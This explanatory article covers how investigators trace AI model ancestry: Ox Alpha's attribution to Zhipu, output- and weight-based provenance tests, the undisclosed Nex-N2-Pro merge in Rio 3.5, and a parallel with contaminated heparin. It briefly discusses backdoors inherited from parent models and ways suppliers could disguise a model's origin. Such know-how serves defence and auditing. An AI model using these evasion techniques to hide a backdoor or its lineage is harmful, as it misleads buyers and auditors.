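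CTGT found other clues in the service around the model. Temperature controls how random a model's output is, and Ox Alpha accepted values only up to 1.0. That limit matched Zhipu's documented range and ruled out Google, OpenAI and xAI. Users could not switch off Ox Alpha's reasoning, which is also true of the GLM-5 reasoning models. When a request had incorrect role information, the service returned the same distinctive error message as the GLM models that Zhipu hosts.

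The eleven token counts point to a family of models but not to the firm running the model, because a company that fine-tuned GLM and hosted the result itself would get the same counts. davedean similarly notes that the method could not distinguish two versions of GLM that shared a tokeniser. The error message and the temperature limit point to the operator. CTGT's case was strong because both kinds of evidence led to Zhipu.

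A comparison of writing styles added less. Dejan had Ox Alpha write 14 texts and checked which of five known models wrote most like each one. The measure was file compression, since two texts with similar phrasing compress better together. Seven of the 14 were closest to GLM-5.3 and three to Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. Random guessing would pick GLM about three times, so seven is suggestive. But the other four candidates all came from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, so the comparison could not show that Ox Alpha was closer to GLM than to other Chinese models such as DeepSeek, Qwen or Kimi.

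At least one clue about Ox Alpha's origin was wrong. *What we know about preview model Ox Alpha* relays a report that the model used an OpenAI tokeniser, and that report had moved suspicion from Zhipu to Microsoft. Tokenisers tend to differ less on ordinary English than on Thai or emoji, so a test on ordinary English could easily produce this mistake.

Zhipu confirmed the attribution on 26 August, two days after CTGT published it. The company repeated it on 31 August in a stock exchange filing, *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026), which identifies Ox-Alpha as the test codename of GLM-5.3-Flash. The company said the anonymous model had processed more than 62 trillion tokens in six days.

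The filing also describes GLM-5.3-Flash as a brand-new architecture with 320 billion weights, whereas GLM-5.3 uses the 743-billion-weight base of GLM-5.2. Ox Alpha therefore shares a tokeniser and a maker with the larger GLM models but apparently not their weights, a difference the token counts could not show. Someone who had found a flaw in GLM-5.2's weights and used the 11-out-of-11 match to trace it to later models would probably have listed Ox Alpha as affected by mistake.

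### What a supplier could have hidden

Most of these clues would have been easy to remove. Cursor could have renamed its model. Zhipu could have reworded an error message, or put a small program in front of the model that accepted higher temperatures and scaled them down.

Token counts take a little more effort to disguise. Zhipu could have reported counts from another company's tokeniser without billing anyone incorrectly, because Ox Alpha was free that week. For a service that charges per token, false counts would mean billing customers for the wrong amount of text. Replacing the tokeniser is much harder because the model learned that tokeniser's vocabulary in training and would need retraining to use another. A subscription product can avoid the problem by not reporting counts.

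A supplier can't hide the model's answers, because it sells them. A test that needs only the answers is harder to block and doesn't depend on someone forgetting to rename a file.

### Comparing answers systematically

Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025) developed such a black-box test in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*. They reasoned that fine-tuning makes only limited changes to a model, so a derived model should agree with its parent more often than with unrelated models. Unrelated models also agree fairly often, so the test has to measure their usual rate of agreement for comparison.

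The investigator first collects a few thousand unfinished sentences of five to twenty words, such as "Scholars carefully examined the fragile". The next word must be hard to predict, because nearly every model would continue "To be or not to" with "be", which reveals nothing about ancestry. The investigator gives each sentence to the suspect model and records only the first token of its reply. If the service allows it, the investigator sets the model to always choose its most likely token. Otherwise, the investigator repeats each prompt and takes the most frequent first token.

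The same sentences then go to every candidate parent, and to a group of control models that are good at the same kind of task but are definitely not ancestors of the suspect. For each of these models, the investigator calculates the share of sentences on which it gave the same token as the suspect:

agreement = (number of identical tokens) ÷ (number of sentences).

If a control model has the highest agreement, the investigator stops without naming a parent. If a candidate does, the investigator checks whether its lead over each other model could be due to chance. A standard statistical test gives each comparison a *p*-value, which is the probability of a lead at least that large if there were no real difference.

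With many comparisons, some will look convincing by chance, so Nikolić and colleagues apply the Holm–Bonferroni correction. The investigator sorts the *p*-values from smallest to largest. With three comparisons and an overall error limit of 5%, the smallest must be below 0.05 ÷ 3 (about 0.017), the next below 0.05 ÷ 2 (0.025), and the largest below 0.05. The candidate counts as the parent only if all three pass.

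FrontDesk, the invented appointment assistant, is descended from Alder. Suppose an investigator suspects this and sends 1,000 sentences to FrontDesk, Alder and three unrelated models used as controls.

| Model | Role | Same first token as FrontDesk |
|---|---|---|
| Alder | suspected parent | 520 of 1,000 |
| Cedar | control | 490 of 1,000 |
| Elm | control | 380 of 1,000 |
| Fir | control | 350 of 1,000 |

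Alder is well ahead of Elm and Fir, with tiny *p*-values for both comparisons. Its lead over Cedar is only three percentage points, which gives a *p*-value of about 0.09. The cutoff is 0.05, so the investigator can't name Alder. With the same percentages over 3,000 sentences, the *p*-value would fall to about 0.01 and the investigator could name Alder.

Using more sentences therefore identifies more true parents. It also makes small differences between unrelated models look significant, for instance when two developers trained on similar text. A statistical test can show that FrontDesk's greater agreement with Alder than with Cedar isn't due to chance, but not that descent is the reason.

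### How well the test works

Nikolić and colleagues tried this on more than 600 models from Hugging Face, with between 30 million and 4 billion weights. Using 3,000 sentences per model, they had a precision (the share of named parents that were correct) of 90–95% and a detection rate of 80–90%. On their set of smaller models, going from 1,000 sentences to 2,000 raised the detection rate from 68% to 77% but lowered the precision from 94% to 92%, which is the trade-off that FrontDesk illustrates. By choosing sentences on which the known models disagreed most, they got about the same accuracy from 500 sentences as from 3,000.

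The method assumes that the true parent agrees with the suspect more than any other model does. This held in 93% of cases in one set and 89% in the other. In the remaining cases, using more sentences would not help, because another model resembled the suspect more than its true parent did.

Precision depended heavily on the choice of controls, and it fell below 10% when the researchers used only four randomly chosen controls on the more varied set. Coding models agree with one another because they all write code, so if the controls are all general-purpose models, that agreement looks like descent. Precision was close to 100% when the investigator already suspected a particular parent, as Fynn's identifier would have allowed for Composer 2.

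The test probably would not have found Kimi in Composer 2 unaided. Kimi K2.5 has about 260 times as many weights as the largest model in the study, though size alone may not matter. Cursor's training was also far heavier than ordinary fine-tuning, and Nikolić and colleagues warn that extensive changes can erase a model's resemblance to its base. Hosted products are also harder to test because the test needs the first token after a bare sentence, whereas a product such as Cursor surrounds the user's text with its own instructions, and Ox Alpha always reasoned before answering. The study also assumed that the supplier wasn't trying to evade the test, but a supplier who knew about it could deliberately vary the model's answers.

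*GLM 5 Behavioral Fingerprint* (2026) profiles a large hosted model from Zhipu, using the dataset from *One Token Is Enough*. Asked for a random number from 1 to 100, GLM 5 answered 42 in all 28 tries. It called heads on every coin flip and chose blue as its colour 15 times out of 29. The full profile has 432 one-word answers across 15 combinations of task and language. Many models may often answer 42, so an investigator would compare the whole profile rather than one answer. This could help identify GLM 5 behind an unfamiliar name. Tracing ancestry would also require the profile to survive further training, and a model trained for months on code may no longer choose 42.

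### Whether the base matters if the product works

VentureBeat argues that Composer 2's base matters less than people think because Cursor added so much to it. Programmers can judge the tool by the code it writes, and on Cursor's own benchmark of real programming tasks Composer 2 scored 61.3, against 44.2 for its predecessor. The Decoder also sees nothing wrong with building on an open model, which it calls common and often sensible, and objects only to Cursor not disclosing it. Cursor had a plausible commercial motive for not doing so, since investors valued it at nearly $30 billion partly as an AI research company.

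Two American committee chairmen take the opposite view, arguing in *Chairmen Moolenaar, Garbarino Announce Joint Investigation into Airbnb, Anysphere* (House Select Committee on China, 2026) that building products on Chinese models threatens critical infrastructure. SpaceX bought Cursor in August. *SpaceX-Owned Cursor Weighs Dropping the Chinese AI Models* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by November, Anysphere had told the committees it planned to explore phasing out such models because of geopolitical risk.

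A model's nationality is weak evidence of a flaw, but knowing the base model can help a buyer decide what to test. CTGT also tested Ox Alpha for censorship, using matched pairs of sensitive and neutral prompts. On Xinjiang and Taiwan, the subjects that Western testers nearly always choose, it answered like an American model. On Xi Jinping and the legitimacy of China's government, it was as restricted as DeepSeek V4 Flash, the most censored model CTGT had tested. Seven topics accounted for almost all of the effect. A buyer who asked only the usual questions would have concluded that the model was uncensored. Knowing that it came from Zhipu would have given them a reason to ask about Chinese domestic politics.

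Buyers can't test a model for every possible flaw, but knowing its ancestry helps them choose which ones to test for. It also helps them act on warnings. If somebody finds a backdoor in Kimi K2.5, a company that knows its programmers use a Kimi derivative can test for the backdoor's trigger or switch tools the same day. Before 20 March, Cursor's customers would have had no reason to think such a warning concerned them.

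VentureBeat is right that the base model hardly matters to a buyer who only wants to know whether the code compiles. It matters much more to a buyer worried about flaws that ordinary use doesn't reveal, and Cursor's benchmark scores provide no evidence about those flaws.

Both cases were milder than the relabelled drums of glycol in Indonesia. Samudera put a false name on its drums, whereas Cursor left a name out, and Ox Alpha was openly listed as the work of an unnamed developer. Neither model's hidden origin is known to have caused harm. In Panama, identifying the poison took much less time than finding its source. With Composer 2 and Ox Alpha, outsiders found the source within hours or days, but they could not tell from its name alone whether the model had inherited anything dangerous.

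## Rio 3.5: reading a model's parents from its weights

Outsiders identified Composer 2 and Ox Alpha without seeing their weights. When a developer publishes the weights, anyone can compare them with those of a suspected parent, which gives much stronger evidence. In June 2026 Nex-AGI, a laboratory in Shanghai, used such a comparison to show that Rio de Janeiro's city government had released a model without naming one of its two parents.

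### A city's model and its missing parent

In April 2026 the city announced Rio 3 Open, a family of six free models from its municipal IT company, IplanRio. The city wanted to develop AI "without depending on foreign platforms", according to AkitaOnRails' *The Rio 3.5 LLM Controversy. Plagiarism?* (2026), a programmer's detailed account of the dispute. IplanRio's president reportedly told the news site Mobile Time that the company had built the models by modifying Alibaba's Qwen.

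Rio 3.5 Open 397B followed in June. It has 397 billion weights and uses about 17 billion of them for each token. On the model's Hugging Face page, IplanRio described it as "Post-trained from Qwen 3.5 397B", meaning that the company had trained Qwen further. IplanRio also thanked the Qwen team and entered Qwen in the `base_model` field. About 70% of models on the site have no usable record of a parent, so this was better documentation than most provide.

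Nex-AGI disputed it on GitHub on 14 June. In the laboratory's repository, the user 00INDEX wrote that Rio's weights were a merge of Nex-AGI's model, Nex-N2-Pro, with Qwen3.5-397B, in proportions of about 0.6 to 0.4. IplanRio was free to make such a merge because both parents have the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone modify and redistribute a model if they pass on the licence and the attribution notices. Nex-AGI complained that it had received no credit.

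Nex-N2-Pro is a fine-tune of the same Qwen model, so on this account Rio's weights equal Qwen's plus a bit more than half of every change that Nex-AGI's training made to them. IplanRio had therefore named the right base model but left out a parent. If Nex-AGI's training had introduced a backdoor, somebody tracing it would have found no published record linking Nex-N2-Pro to Rio.

### What the model called itself

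IplanRio ran Rio with a system prompt that began "You are Rio". Nex-AGI removed the prompt and asked the model 120 questions about its identity. According to AkitaOnRails, 95 of the answers (79%) gave the name Nex, 88 mentioned Nex-AGI, and none mentioned Rio. Some answers also repeated Nex-AGI's description of itself word for word, according to *Rio de Janeiro's "homegrown" LLM appears to be a merge* (2026), which reposts the opening of Nex-AGI's report.

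These answers suggest some connection with Nex-N2-Pro, but several kinds of connection could produce them. If IplanRio had fine-tuned Qwen on text generated by Nex-N2-Pro, the resulting model might also have called itself Nex without containing any of Nex's weights. AkitaOnRails adds that contaminated training data or badly designed questions can make a model give another model's name. Nex-AGI had to examine the weights to tell these possibilities apart.

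### From one weight to billions

If Rio is a merge of these two parents, every one of its weights should satisfy

Rio − Qwen ≈ α(Nex − Qwen),

with about the same α, Nex's share of the merge, throughout. Take an invented weight that is 0.200 in Qwen and 0.300 in Nex, so that Nex-AGI's training raised it by 0.100. If the same weight is 0.257 in Rio, it has risen by 0.057, and α is 0.057 ÷ 0.100 = 0.57.

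A single weight is not evidence of a merge, because some value of α fits any number. If the weight in Rio had been 0.190, for example, α would have been −0.10. The test is whether other weights give the same α. The table adds two more invented weights and compares a merge with a model fine-tuned from Qwen without Nex.

| Weight | Qwen | Nex | Merge | α for the merge | Separate fine-tune | α for the fine-tune |
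|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.200 | 0.300 | 0.2570 | 0.57 | 0.190 | −0.10 |
| 2 | −0.500 | −0.520 | −0.5114 | 0.57 | −0.507 | 0.35 |
| 3 | 0.080 | 0.050 | 0.0629 | 0.57 | 0.110 | −1.00 |

Each weight in the merge differs from Qwen's in the same direction as Nex's does, but by 57% as much. The separate fine-tune's weights were shaped by its own training data, so its values of α are scattered.

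Nex-AGI calculated α for each tensor, a block of weights that does one job in one layer, across all 60 layers of the network. AkitaOnRails reports that α was 0.571 for the experts, the specialised sub-networks that divide the model's work, and 0.574 for the output layer. It was 0.585 for attention, which relates words to one another, and 0.586 for linear attention, a variant that needs less computation. Nex-AGI also measured the cosine similarity between Rio's changes from Qwen and Nex's, which shows how closely the two sets of changes point in the same direction. The components scored between 0.984 and 0.993, where 1 is a perfect match.

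Ordinary fine-tuning would not produce such a high cosine. Bin Adil and Aamir note that separate training runs from a shared base change the weights in nearly unrelated directions, so the cosine should be close to 0. For two random directions in a tensor of n weights, the cosine varies around 0 with a standard deviation of about 1/√n. With 16 million weights that is 0.00025, so a cosine of 0.99 is almost 4,000 standard deviations away. Nex-AGI presumably used a similar calculation when it put the match at thousands of standard deviations. That figure is somewhat exaggerated, since two real fine-tunes may have learned some of the same things. Nex-AGI also tried to express other fine-tunes as blends in the same way and could not, which is a better control.

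IplanRio probably didn't make Rio 3.5 by fine-tuning Nex-N2-Pro directly. The weights would then have started at Nex's values and moved a little, leaving α near 1. It is hard to see why training would move every part of the network about 42% of the way back to Qwen.

Nex-AGI's headline gives the proportions as 0.6 and 0.4, although its own fits range from 0.57 to 0.59. The fits also leave part of the squared difference between Rio and Qwen unexplained, 1.4% at a cosine of 0.993 and 3.2% at 0.984. Rounding, a more elaborate merging method or a little further training might account for some of this. Nex-AGI wrote that it had found no evidence that IplanRio did any training of its own, which is fair, but the fits are too loose to show that there was none.

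### The wrong file

IplanRio confirmed the merge within days. It told the Brazilian technology site TecMundo that staff had mistakenly published test files instead of the final version (Gonçalves, 2026, *Prefeitura do Rio é acusada de cópia ao lançar modelo de IA*). The company chose this method because merging requires little computing power. It said it planned to train the merged model further through on-policy distillation, in which a student model generates its own answers and learns from a stronger teacher model's feedback on them.

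In the corrected card for *Rio-3.5-Open-397B*, prefeitura-rio names both parents, apologises "profusely" and promises the correct model as soon as possible. AkitaOnRails notes that the correction came an hour after the accusation, and that IplanRio then removed many of the weight files.

The explanation fits the evidence from the weights, because a merge uploaded before the distillation step would look just as Nex-AGI described. It does not account for the missing credit. The distilled model would also have descended from Nex-N2-Pro, so the launch card would have been wrong whichever file was uploaded. IplanRio attributed the omission to human error.

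On 20 June IplanRio was still promising the correct model on the model card, and Hugging Face was showing 190,694 downloads for the previous month. It is unclear whether the distilled version ever appeared. No one independent seems to have replicated the weight analysis either. AkitaOnRails calls Nex-AGI's evidence strong but did not repeat the analysis. The parentage is no longer in doubt, since IplanRio has admitted the merge, but the proportions come only from Nex-AGI, which has an interest in the result. Anyone with the three sets of weights can check the proportions, which Composer 2's customers could never do, but because IplanRio has removed files, they would first have to find a copy of the original upload.

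AkitaOnRails tested the two parents on a programming task and scored Nex-N2-Pro at 83 out of 100 and Qwen at 42. This is weak evidence, because he used only one task and did not test Rio itself. Still, if Rio was better than Qwen at programming, the most likely reason is Nex-AGI's training, and a reader of the launch card would have credited IplanRio. Merging in so much of the weaker parent may even have made Rio worse than Nex-N2-Pro, as Nex-AGI suggested.

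### Copies that kept the old label

By the time IplanRio corrected its card, other people had copied the model along with its description. *Rio 3.5 Open 397B*, a re-upload on Hugging Face, still has the line about post-training from Qwen and lists an MIT licence. AkitaOnRails points out that IplanRio could apply that licence to its own additions but could not use it to cancel the Apache conditions on Nex and Qwen. So anyone who relies on the re-upload's card may get the licence wrong as well as the ancestry. A page also titled *Rio 3.5 Open 397B*, where the AI company Interfaze compares the model with its own product, had the launch description on 29 July, six weeks after the correction.

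Makers of quantised copies described Rio's origins differently. *Rio 3.5 Open 397B GGUF*, by tarruda, names both parents and links to Nex-AGI's analysis, which tarruda admits not having verified. *Rio 3.5 Open 397B NVFP4* refers to "Rio's post-trained weights". Its maker noticed that a small extra component supplied with Rio, which speeds up the model by predicting its next few tokens, worked badly. The maker's explanation was that the component had been trained for plain Qwen3.5 and that Rio's post-training had since changed the weights. The mismatch was real, but a merge with Nex would cause it just as well, a possibility the maker had no reason to consider after reading the launch card.

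A re-uploader passes on a model's description as it stood on the day of copying, much as the traders passed on glycol certificates. The Hub doesn't update the copied description when the original changes. Somebody looking for descendants of Nex-N2-Pro would have to search for copies of Rio by name, and would miss any that had been renamed.

Nex-AGI's own labelling also had flaws. A Hugging Face user complained that the site's model tree did not show the laboratory's smaller model, Nex-N2-mini, as a fine-tune, and that the page mentioned its origin only once, two-thirds of the way down. Nex-AGI replied that it had never meant to overlook Qwen's work. Its model card, which the hosting company FriendliAI reproduces, states that both Nex-N2 models are post-trained versions of Qwen3.5. Software that follows the `base_model` field could not have found this information, though a patient reader could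 have.

### Testing whether two models are related at all

Nex-AGI recognised its own model's name in Rio's answers, so it knew which weights to compare. Often an investigator has only a vague suspicion and must first ask whether two models' weights share any ancestry. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) answers this with a *p*-value. It defines two models as independent if their training started from separate random weights, even if the developers then used the same data.

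The test depends on the order of a network's neurons, or hidden units, which fine-tuning mostly preserves. Training from scratch starts with random weights, so the order is arbitrary, and unit 7 in one network has no special relation to unit 7 in a separately trained one. The test pairs each unit in a layer of one model with a similar unit in the other, using every unit once, and then checks how closely the paired units' positions agree, 1 with 1 and 2 with 2.

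If the models are independent, every order is equally likely. A layer of four units would then line up perfectly once in 24 tries (4 × 3 × 2 × 1), and a layer of ten once in 3,628,800. Real layers have thousands of units. Partial alignment also counts as evidence, and the test combines the results from all layers into one *p*-value. Because the calculation starts from the known randomness of the initial weights, the *p*-value is exact and requires no comparison with unrelated models.

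Zhu and colleagues ran the test on all 210 pairs of 21 models with the architecture of Meta's Llama 2 7B, and it found all 69 related pairs. Llama 2 and its descendants gave *p*-values below 2.2 × 10⁻³⁰⁸, about the smallest number that ordinary computer arithmetic can hold, while Llama 2 and unrelated models gave unremarkable values such as 0.36 and 0.60. The test detected descent even in the mathematics model Llemma, which had been trained on 750 billion further tokens, more than a third of the amount in Llama 2's original training. Comparing the models' outputs worked much less well. By that measure Code Llama, which Meta made from Llama 2, looked less like its parent than two independent models did.

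*Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025 preprint) also compares Miqu-70B, a leaked Mistral model, with Meta's Llama 2 70B and reports a *p*-value at the same tiny limit. For Llama 3.1 70B, a later Meta model, the *p*-value against Llama 2 70B was 0.571, so a shared maker and a similar size were not enough to trigger the test.

But this test could not have settled the dispute over Rio. It would have shown that Rio, Nex-N2-Pro and Qwen3.5 were related, which everyone already knew. It would have given the same result whether Nex was Rio's parent or its sibling, a separate fine-tune of Qwen that IplanRio had never used. Zhu and colleagues leave reconstructing family trees to future work.

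### Recovering a merge's recipe

To tell a parent from a sibling, an investigator can estimate how much each candidate contributed. Nex-AGI did this for one pair of parents. Bin Adil and Aamir's tool modelDNA, released in July 2026, does it for any list of candidates with compatible weights. It uses only a small sample of each model's weights.

For a model with seven billion weights, modelDNA reads 100 to 300 megabytes instead of the full 15 gigabytes. It samples 32 blocks of 16,384 weights from each large tensor, or about half a million weights per tensor. The blocks are pseudorandom, but their positions depend only on a fixed seed and the tensor's function, layer and size, so modelDNA samples the same positions in any two models of the same shape. Merges can therefore be detected by comparing samples. If every weight in a merged model is 57% of the corresponding Nex weight plus 43% of the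 Qwen weight, the same relationship holds between the three models' samples.

The tool then looks for the proportions that best reproduce the merged model's sample. A plain regression is unreliable here, because fine-tunes of one base are almost identical, with cosines of 0.99 or more. Shares of 0.9 and 0.1 may then fit hardly better than 0.1 and 0.9. Bin Adil and Aamir solve this by requiring the shares to add up to 1, which lets them subtract the base from every model first:

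merge − base ≈ β₁(parent 1 − base) + β₂(parent 2 − base).

Here β₁ and β₂ are the two parents' shares, and the base's share is the remainder. The subtraction leaves only the changes from each parent's training. These changes point in nearly unrelated directions, so one set of shares usually fits far better than the others. If Nex is the only parent besides the base, this reduces to the equation Nex-AGI used.

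Bin Adil and Aamir checked the method against merges with published recipes. The maker of Monarch-7B had combined three models in shares of 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30, and modelDNA recovered 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291.

Even so, the tool marked Monarch-7B as ambiguous. It reports a merge only if the blend removes at least 30% of the mismatch left by the best single parent. An exact merge removes nearly all of that mismatch, and a merge that was later fine-tuned removes about 40%. A sibling that isn't a merge can still reach 25%, because adding an irrelevant second parent always improves the fit a little. Monarch-7B reached only 22%, partly because its merging method had randomly discarded many of the parents' changes. The threshold is meant to keep ordinary fine-tunes from being labeled as merges, but in this case it rejected a correct answer.

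A rough calculation from Nex-AGI's figures puts Rio between 75% and 84% on this scale, depending on the component. The comparison is loose because Bin Adil and Aamir set the scale on much smaller models, but it suggests a merge with little or no later training. That is equally consistent with Nex-AGI's accusation and with IplanRio's explanation that the file had not yet been through distillation.

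The result also depends on which candidates the investigator thinks of. Bin Adil and Aamir tried the method on AlphaMonarch-7B, a descendant of Monarch-7B. When Monarch-7B was on the list, the method correctly gave it a share of 1.000. When the list had more distant ancestors but not Monarch-7B, the method gave one of AlphaMonarch's grandparents a share of 0.44, which doesn't match any actual step in the model's creation. An investigator of Rio who listed only Qwen would probably have concluded that the launch card was right.

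### Why a similarity score needs a background

An earlier dispute shows how a single number can mislead. In July 2025 an anonymous group calling itself HonestAGI compared Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE with Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. The group measured how widely each layer's attention weights were spread around their average. The two models' curves, plotted from the first layer to the last, had a correlation of 0.927. Huawei denied deriving Pangu from Qwen. The group's analysis later went offline, and according to Bin Adil and Aamir, no neutral party could rerun it.

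The correlation of 0.927 measures how similar the two models' curves are, not how much of Qwen Huawei copied. Interpreting it requires a background distribution, the range of scores that unrelated models get on the same measure. Unrelated models can also have similar curves, perhaps because developers use similar designs and training methods. On HonestAGI's figures, unrelated pairs scored roughly 0.3 to 0.7, so a score of 0.65 would be no evidence of copying. The same score would be overwhelming evidence on a measure that compares individual weights, where Bin Adil and Aamir found 0.003 for an unrelated pair.

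Against that background, 0.927 was suspicious, but how suspicious depends on how many unrelated pairs the group had compared and which ones. A sample of twenty might not include the rare unrelated pair that scores 0.93 by coincidence. If the pairs differed more in design than Pangu and Qwen did, their scores would be too low for a fair comparison. A large public collection of unrelated pairs would have resolved much of this uncertainty, and an outsider with the weights could have checked the rest. Without that collection and that check, the accusation remains unproven.

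Bin Adil and Aamir designed modelDNA with this dispute in mind. It reports every score next to the background from its own database and describes a match as "statistically consistent with derivation". It gives each possible parent a probability and names one only if that probability is 0.90 or above. Between 0.50 and 0.90, it labels the evidence inconclusive.

They tested the tool on models whose publishers had documented their parentage somewhere other than the `base_model` field. It picked the right parent from eight candidates for all 13 models, and none of the 107 unrelated pairs reached 0.90. The lowest score for a true parent was 0.94, and the highest for an unrelated pair was 0.66. The paper also states that nothing scored between 0.50 and 0.90, which contradicts the 0.66 figure. They excluded two harder cases from the count. The tool found no match for SOLAR-10.7B, whose makers had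 added layers to an existing model, and it abstained on a quantised copy in a format it cannot unpack.

This is a good result on a small benchmark, as Bin Adil and Aamir stress. A tool that wrongly matched 1% of unrelated pairs would still have about a one-in-three chance of making no mistakes on 107 such pairs, assuming the pairs are independent (0.99¹⁰⁷ ≈ 0.34). At that error rate, scanning 100,000 unrelated pairs on the Hub would produce about 1,000 false matches.

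Bin Adil and Aamir regard a false accusation as worse than missing a true parent. That ranking is reasonable when the result may appear in a newspaper or a lawsuit, but it should probably be reversed when tracing a dangerous flaw. If somebody found a backdoor in Nex-N2-Pro, the owner of a wrongly suspected model would have to run an unnecessary test, while a missed descendant would stay in use with the backdoor intact. An investigator could reasonably test every model that scored above 0.50, but accuse nobody until the evidence was much stronger.

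### What the weights don't show

Rio's merge was easy to detect because IplanRio had done nothing to disguise it. A developer who wants to hide a model's ancestry can defeat some of these tests by altering the weights in ways that leave the model's answers unchanged. Zhu and colleagues therefore built a more robust version of their test. It still detected a descendant of Llama 2 after they had retrained parts of the network from scratch, one layer at a time. It also identified which layers Meta had reused from Llama 3.1 8B in a smaller model. This version lacks the mathematical guarantee behind the *p*-value, though its score behaved like a *p*-value in their experiments.

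Bin Adil and Aamir combine several measures, so that a developer disguising a model's ancestry has to defeat all of them. They also treat disagreement between the measures as a warning sign. They don't claim to catch a determined opponent, since published attacks have already beaten methods researchers thought were robust. Finding no match is therefore weaker evidence than finding one, especially if the developer had a reason to hide the model's ancestry.

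Comparing weights does not reveal distillation, even when nobody tries to hide it, because the student never contained any of the teacher's weights. Zhu and colleagues count a teacher and its student as independent if their training started from different random numbers. This limit applies to the final version of Rio, which IplanRio promised to upload. According to the corrected card, that version learned from "a stronger model", which the card does not name. A weight comparison could find Qwen and Nex in it, but not the teacher.

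## Heparin, 2007–08: an adulterant that passed the standard tests

The syrup makers in Indonesia and India could have caught the glycol with an existing test, but buyers of heparin had no such test. Heparin is a blood thinner that hospitals give before some operations and during dialysis. In 2007 a cheap imitation of it passed the official quality tests and reached patients in the United States and Germany, many of whom had severe allergic reactions. Scientists identified the imitation within three months of the first report to the FDA, but nobody has established who added it.

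### From village workshops to dialysis clinics

Most heparin comes from pig intestines, and Chinese pigs supply the raw material for more than half of the world's finished heparin. GAO's *Food and Drug Administration* (2010), a report by the auditing agency of the US Congress, describes the supply chain. Thousands of small pig farms process intestines into crude heparin in village workshops. Traders called consolidators collect batches, or lots, from various workshops and mix them into a single lot. They sell it to a manufacturer, which refines it into the active ingredient.

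Baxter Healthcare, which made about half of the heparin sold in the United States, bought its active ingredient from Scientific Protein Laboratories (SPL). SPL had one plant in Wisconsin and another, Changzhou SPL, in China. Baxter put the ingredient into vials, and clinics injected it into dialysis patients.

Few outsiders had looked closely at the Changzhou plant. According to the Pew Charitable Trusts, an American research foundation, the FDA approved the plant without an inspection, partly because the agency confused it with another site in its database. Baxter began receiving heparin from Changzhou in 2004 but relied on another company's earlier assessment and did not audit the plant itself until 2007. China classified the site as a chemical plant, so its drug regulator probably never checked it either.

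Pew reports that the imitation cost about a hundredth as much to produce as heparin. One industry insider estimated that somebody made one to three tons of it, for a profit of $1 million to $3 million. Pew links the fraud to a disease that had reduced China's pig herds and to the price of heparin, which more than doubled between May and November 2007. The price rise may explain why the practice spread, but not why it began, because firms that later tested stored samples found contaminated crude heparin from May 2006, a year earlier.

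### What pooling does to a bad lot

Consolidators pool lots because a single workshop produces too little to interest a refinery. Pooling also makes an adulterant harder to detect and its source harder to find. Suppose fifty workshops each produce 10 kg of crude heparin, and one replaces half of its lot with the imitation. Five consolidators each combine the lots of ten workshops, and a refinery combines the five pooled lots.

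| Tier | Size of the lot | Share of imitation | Workshops that could be the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workshop | 10 kg | 50% | 1 |
| Consolidator | 100 kg | 5% | 10 |
| Refinery | 500 kg | 1% | 50 |

The same 5 kg of imitation heparin is present at every tier. A test that can detect 2% would find it in the consolidator's lot but miss it in the refinery's larger lot, from which it would reach patients supplied by all fifty workshops instead of one.

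Stored samples would solve the second problem. If the refinery had kept a sample of each consolidator's lot, five tests would show which consolidator had delivered the imitation. If that consolidator had kept samples from its workshops, ten more tests would identify the workshop responsible. Without the samples, an investigator has a list of fifty workshops and no chemical way to choose between them.

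The real contamination was too heavy to have come from one workshop in fifty. At a briefing on 19 March 2008, the FDA (2008) said the imitation made up roughly 2% to 50% of the active ingredient in some samples. In the invented chain, a single workshop delivering nothing but imitation could not raise its share of the refinery's lot above 2%, although refining changes the proportions somewhat by removing other material. Either many workshops were adding the imitation, or somebody was adding it after the lots had been pooled. FDA investigators told GAO they believed that Chinese makers of crude heparin had added more and more of it to cut costs.

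Merging models is also a kind of pooling. The merged weights can show each parent's share, as they did for Monarch-7B, whereas crude heparin carries no comparable mark of the village it came from.

### Why the tests missed it

The United States Pharmacopeia (USP), an independent body, sets the official tests for American medicines. Its heparin standard dated from 1950. Heparin is hard to define chemically because it is a mixture of sugar chains that vary in length and in the pattern of their sulfate groups. Laboratories therefore judged it largely by measuring how well a sample slowed clotting compared with a sample of known strength.

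*Tools for the Quality Control of Pharmaceutical Heparin*, a review of these methods, points out that regulators assumed any adulterant would dilute the heparin, lower its potency and so make the sample fail. An inert powder would do that, but this adulterant was oversulfated chondroitin sulfate (OSCS), which also slows clotting. Chemists can make OSCS by attaching extra sulfate groups to ordinary chondroitin sulfate, a cheap substance from animal cartilage that people take for sore joints.

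If a share *x* of a lot is adulterant, and the effects simply add up, the potency of the lot is

(1 − *x*) × potency of heparin + *x* × potency of adulterant.

Suppose that pure heparin scores 150 units per milligram and the minimum for sale is 120 (both figures are invented). A lot that is 30% starch scores 105 and fails. But if the adulterant itself scores 100, a lot that is half adulterant scores 125 and passes, even though the adulterant is a good deal weaker than heparin.

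The other tests also missed the adulterant. HospiMedica's *Oversulfated Chondroitin Sulfate Bioassay Developed to Protect Heparin Supplies* (2008) reports that laboratories checked for stray proteins, lipids and DNA, but had no test for foreign sugar chains. The infrared test for glycerin had a similar weakness, but a second official glycerin test could measure the known poisons. Benchmarks for AI models also measure function, which is one reason a model with a backdoor can pass an ordinary evaluation.

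### Patients reacted before any test failed

Dialysis patients began to fall ill about a year and a half after the earliest known contaminated lot. No supplier's controls had detected a problem in that time.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2006 | Earliest crude heparin later found to contain OSCS |
| 19 November 2007 | Start of the period in which health officials later counted reactions |
| 4 January 2008 | FDA first hears of reactions in dialysis patients |
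| 9 January | Health officials suspect Baxter's heparin |
| 17 January | Baxter recalls nine lots |
| Late February | FDA can tell suspect lots from good ones |
| 29 February | Baxter recalls all its heparin vials |
| 6 March | FDA publishes its screening methods |
| 17 March | FDA identifies OSCS |
| 18 June | New official tests take effect |

Investigators first suspected a medical device, and the FDA contacted its manufacturer. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) then compared 21 dialysis facilities that had reported reactions with 23 that had not. All 21 facilities with reactions used Baxter's heparin, compared with only one of the others. According to PharmTech (2008), the CDC counted 152 reactions in 113 patients by the end of January.

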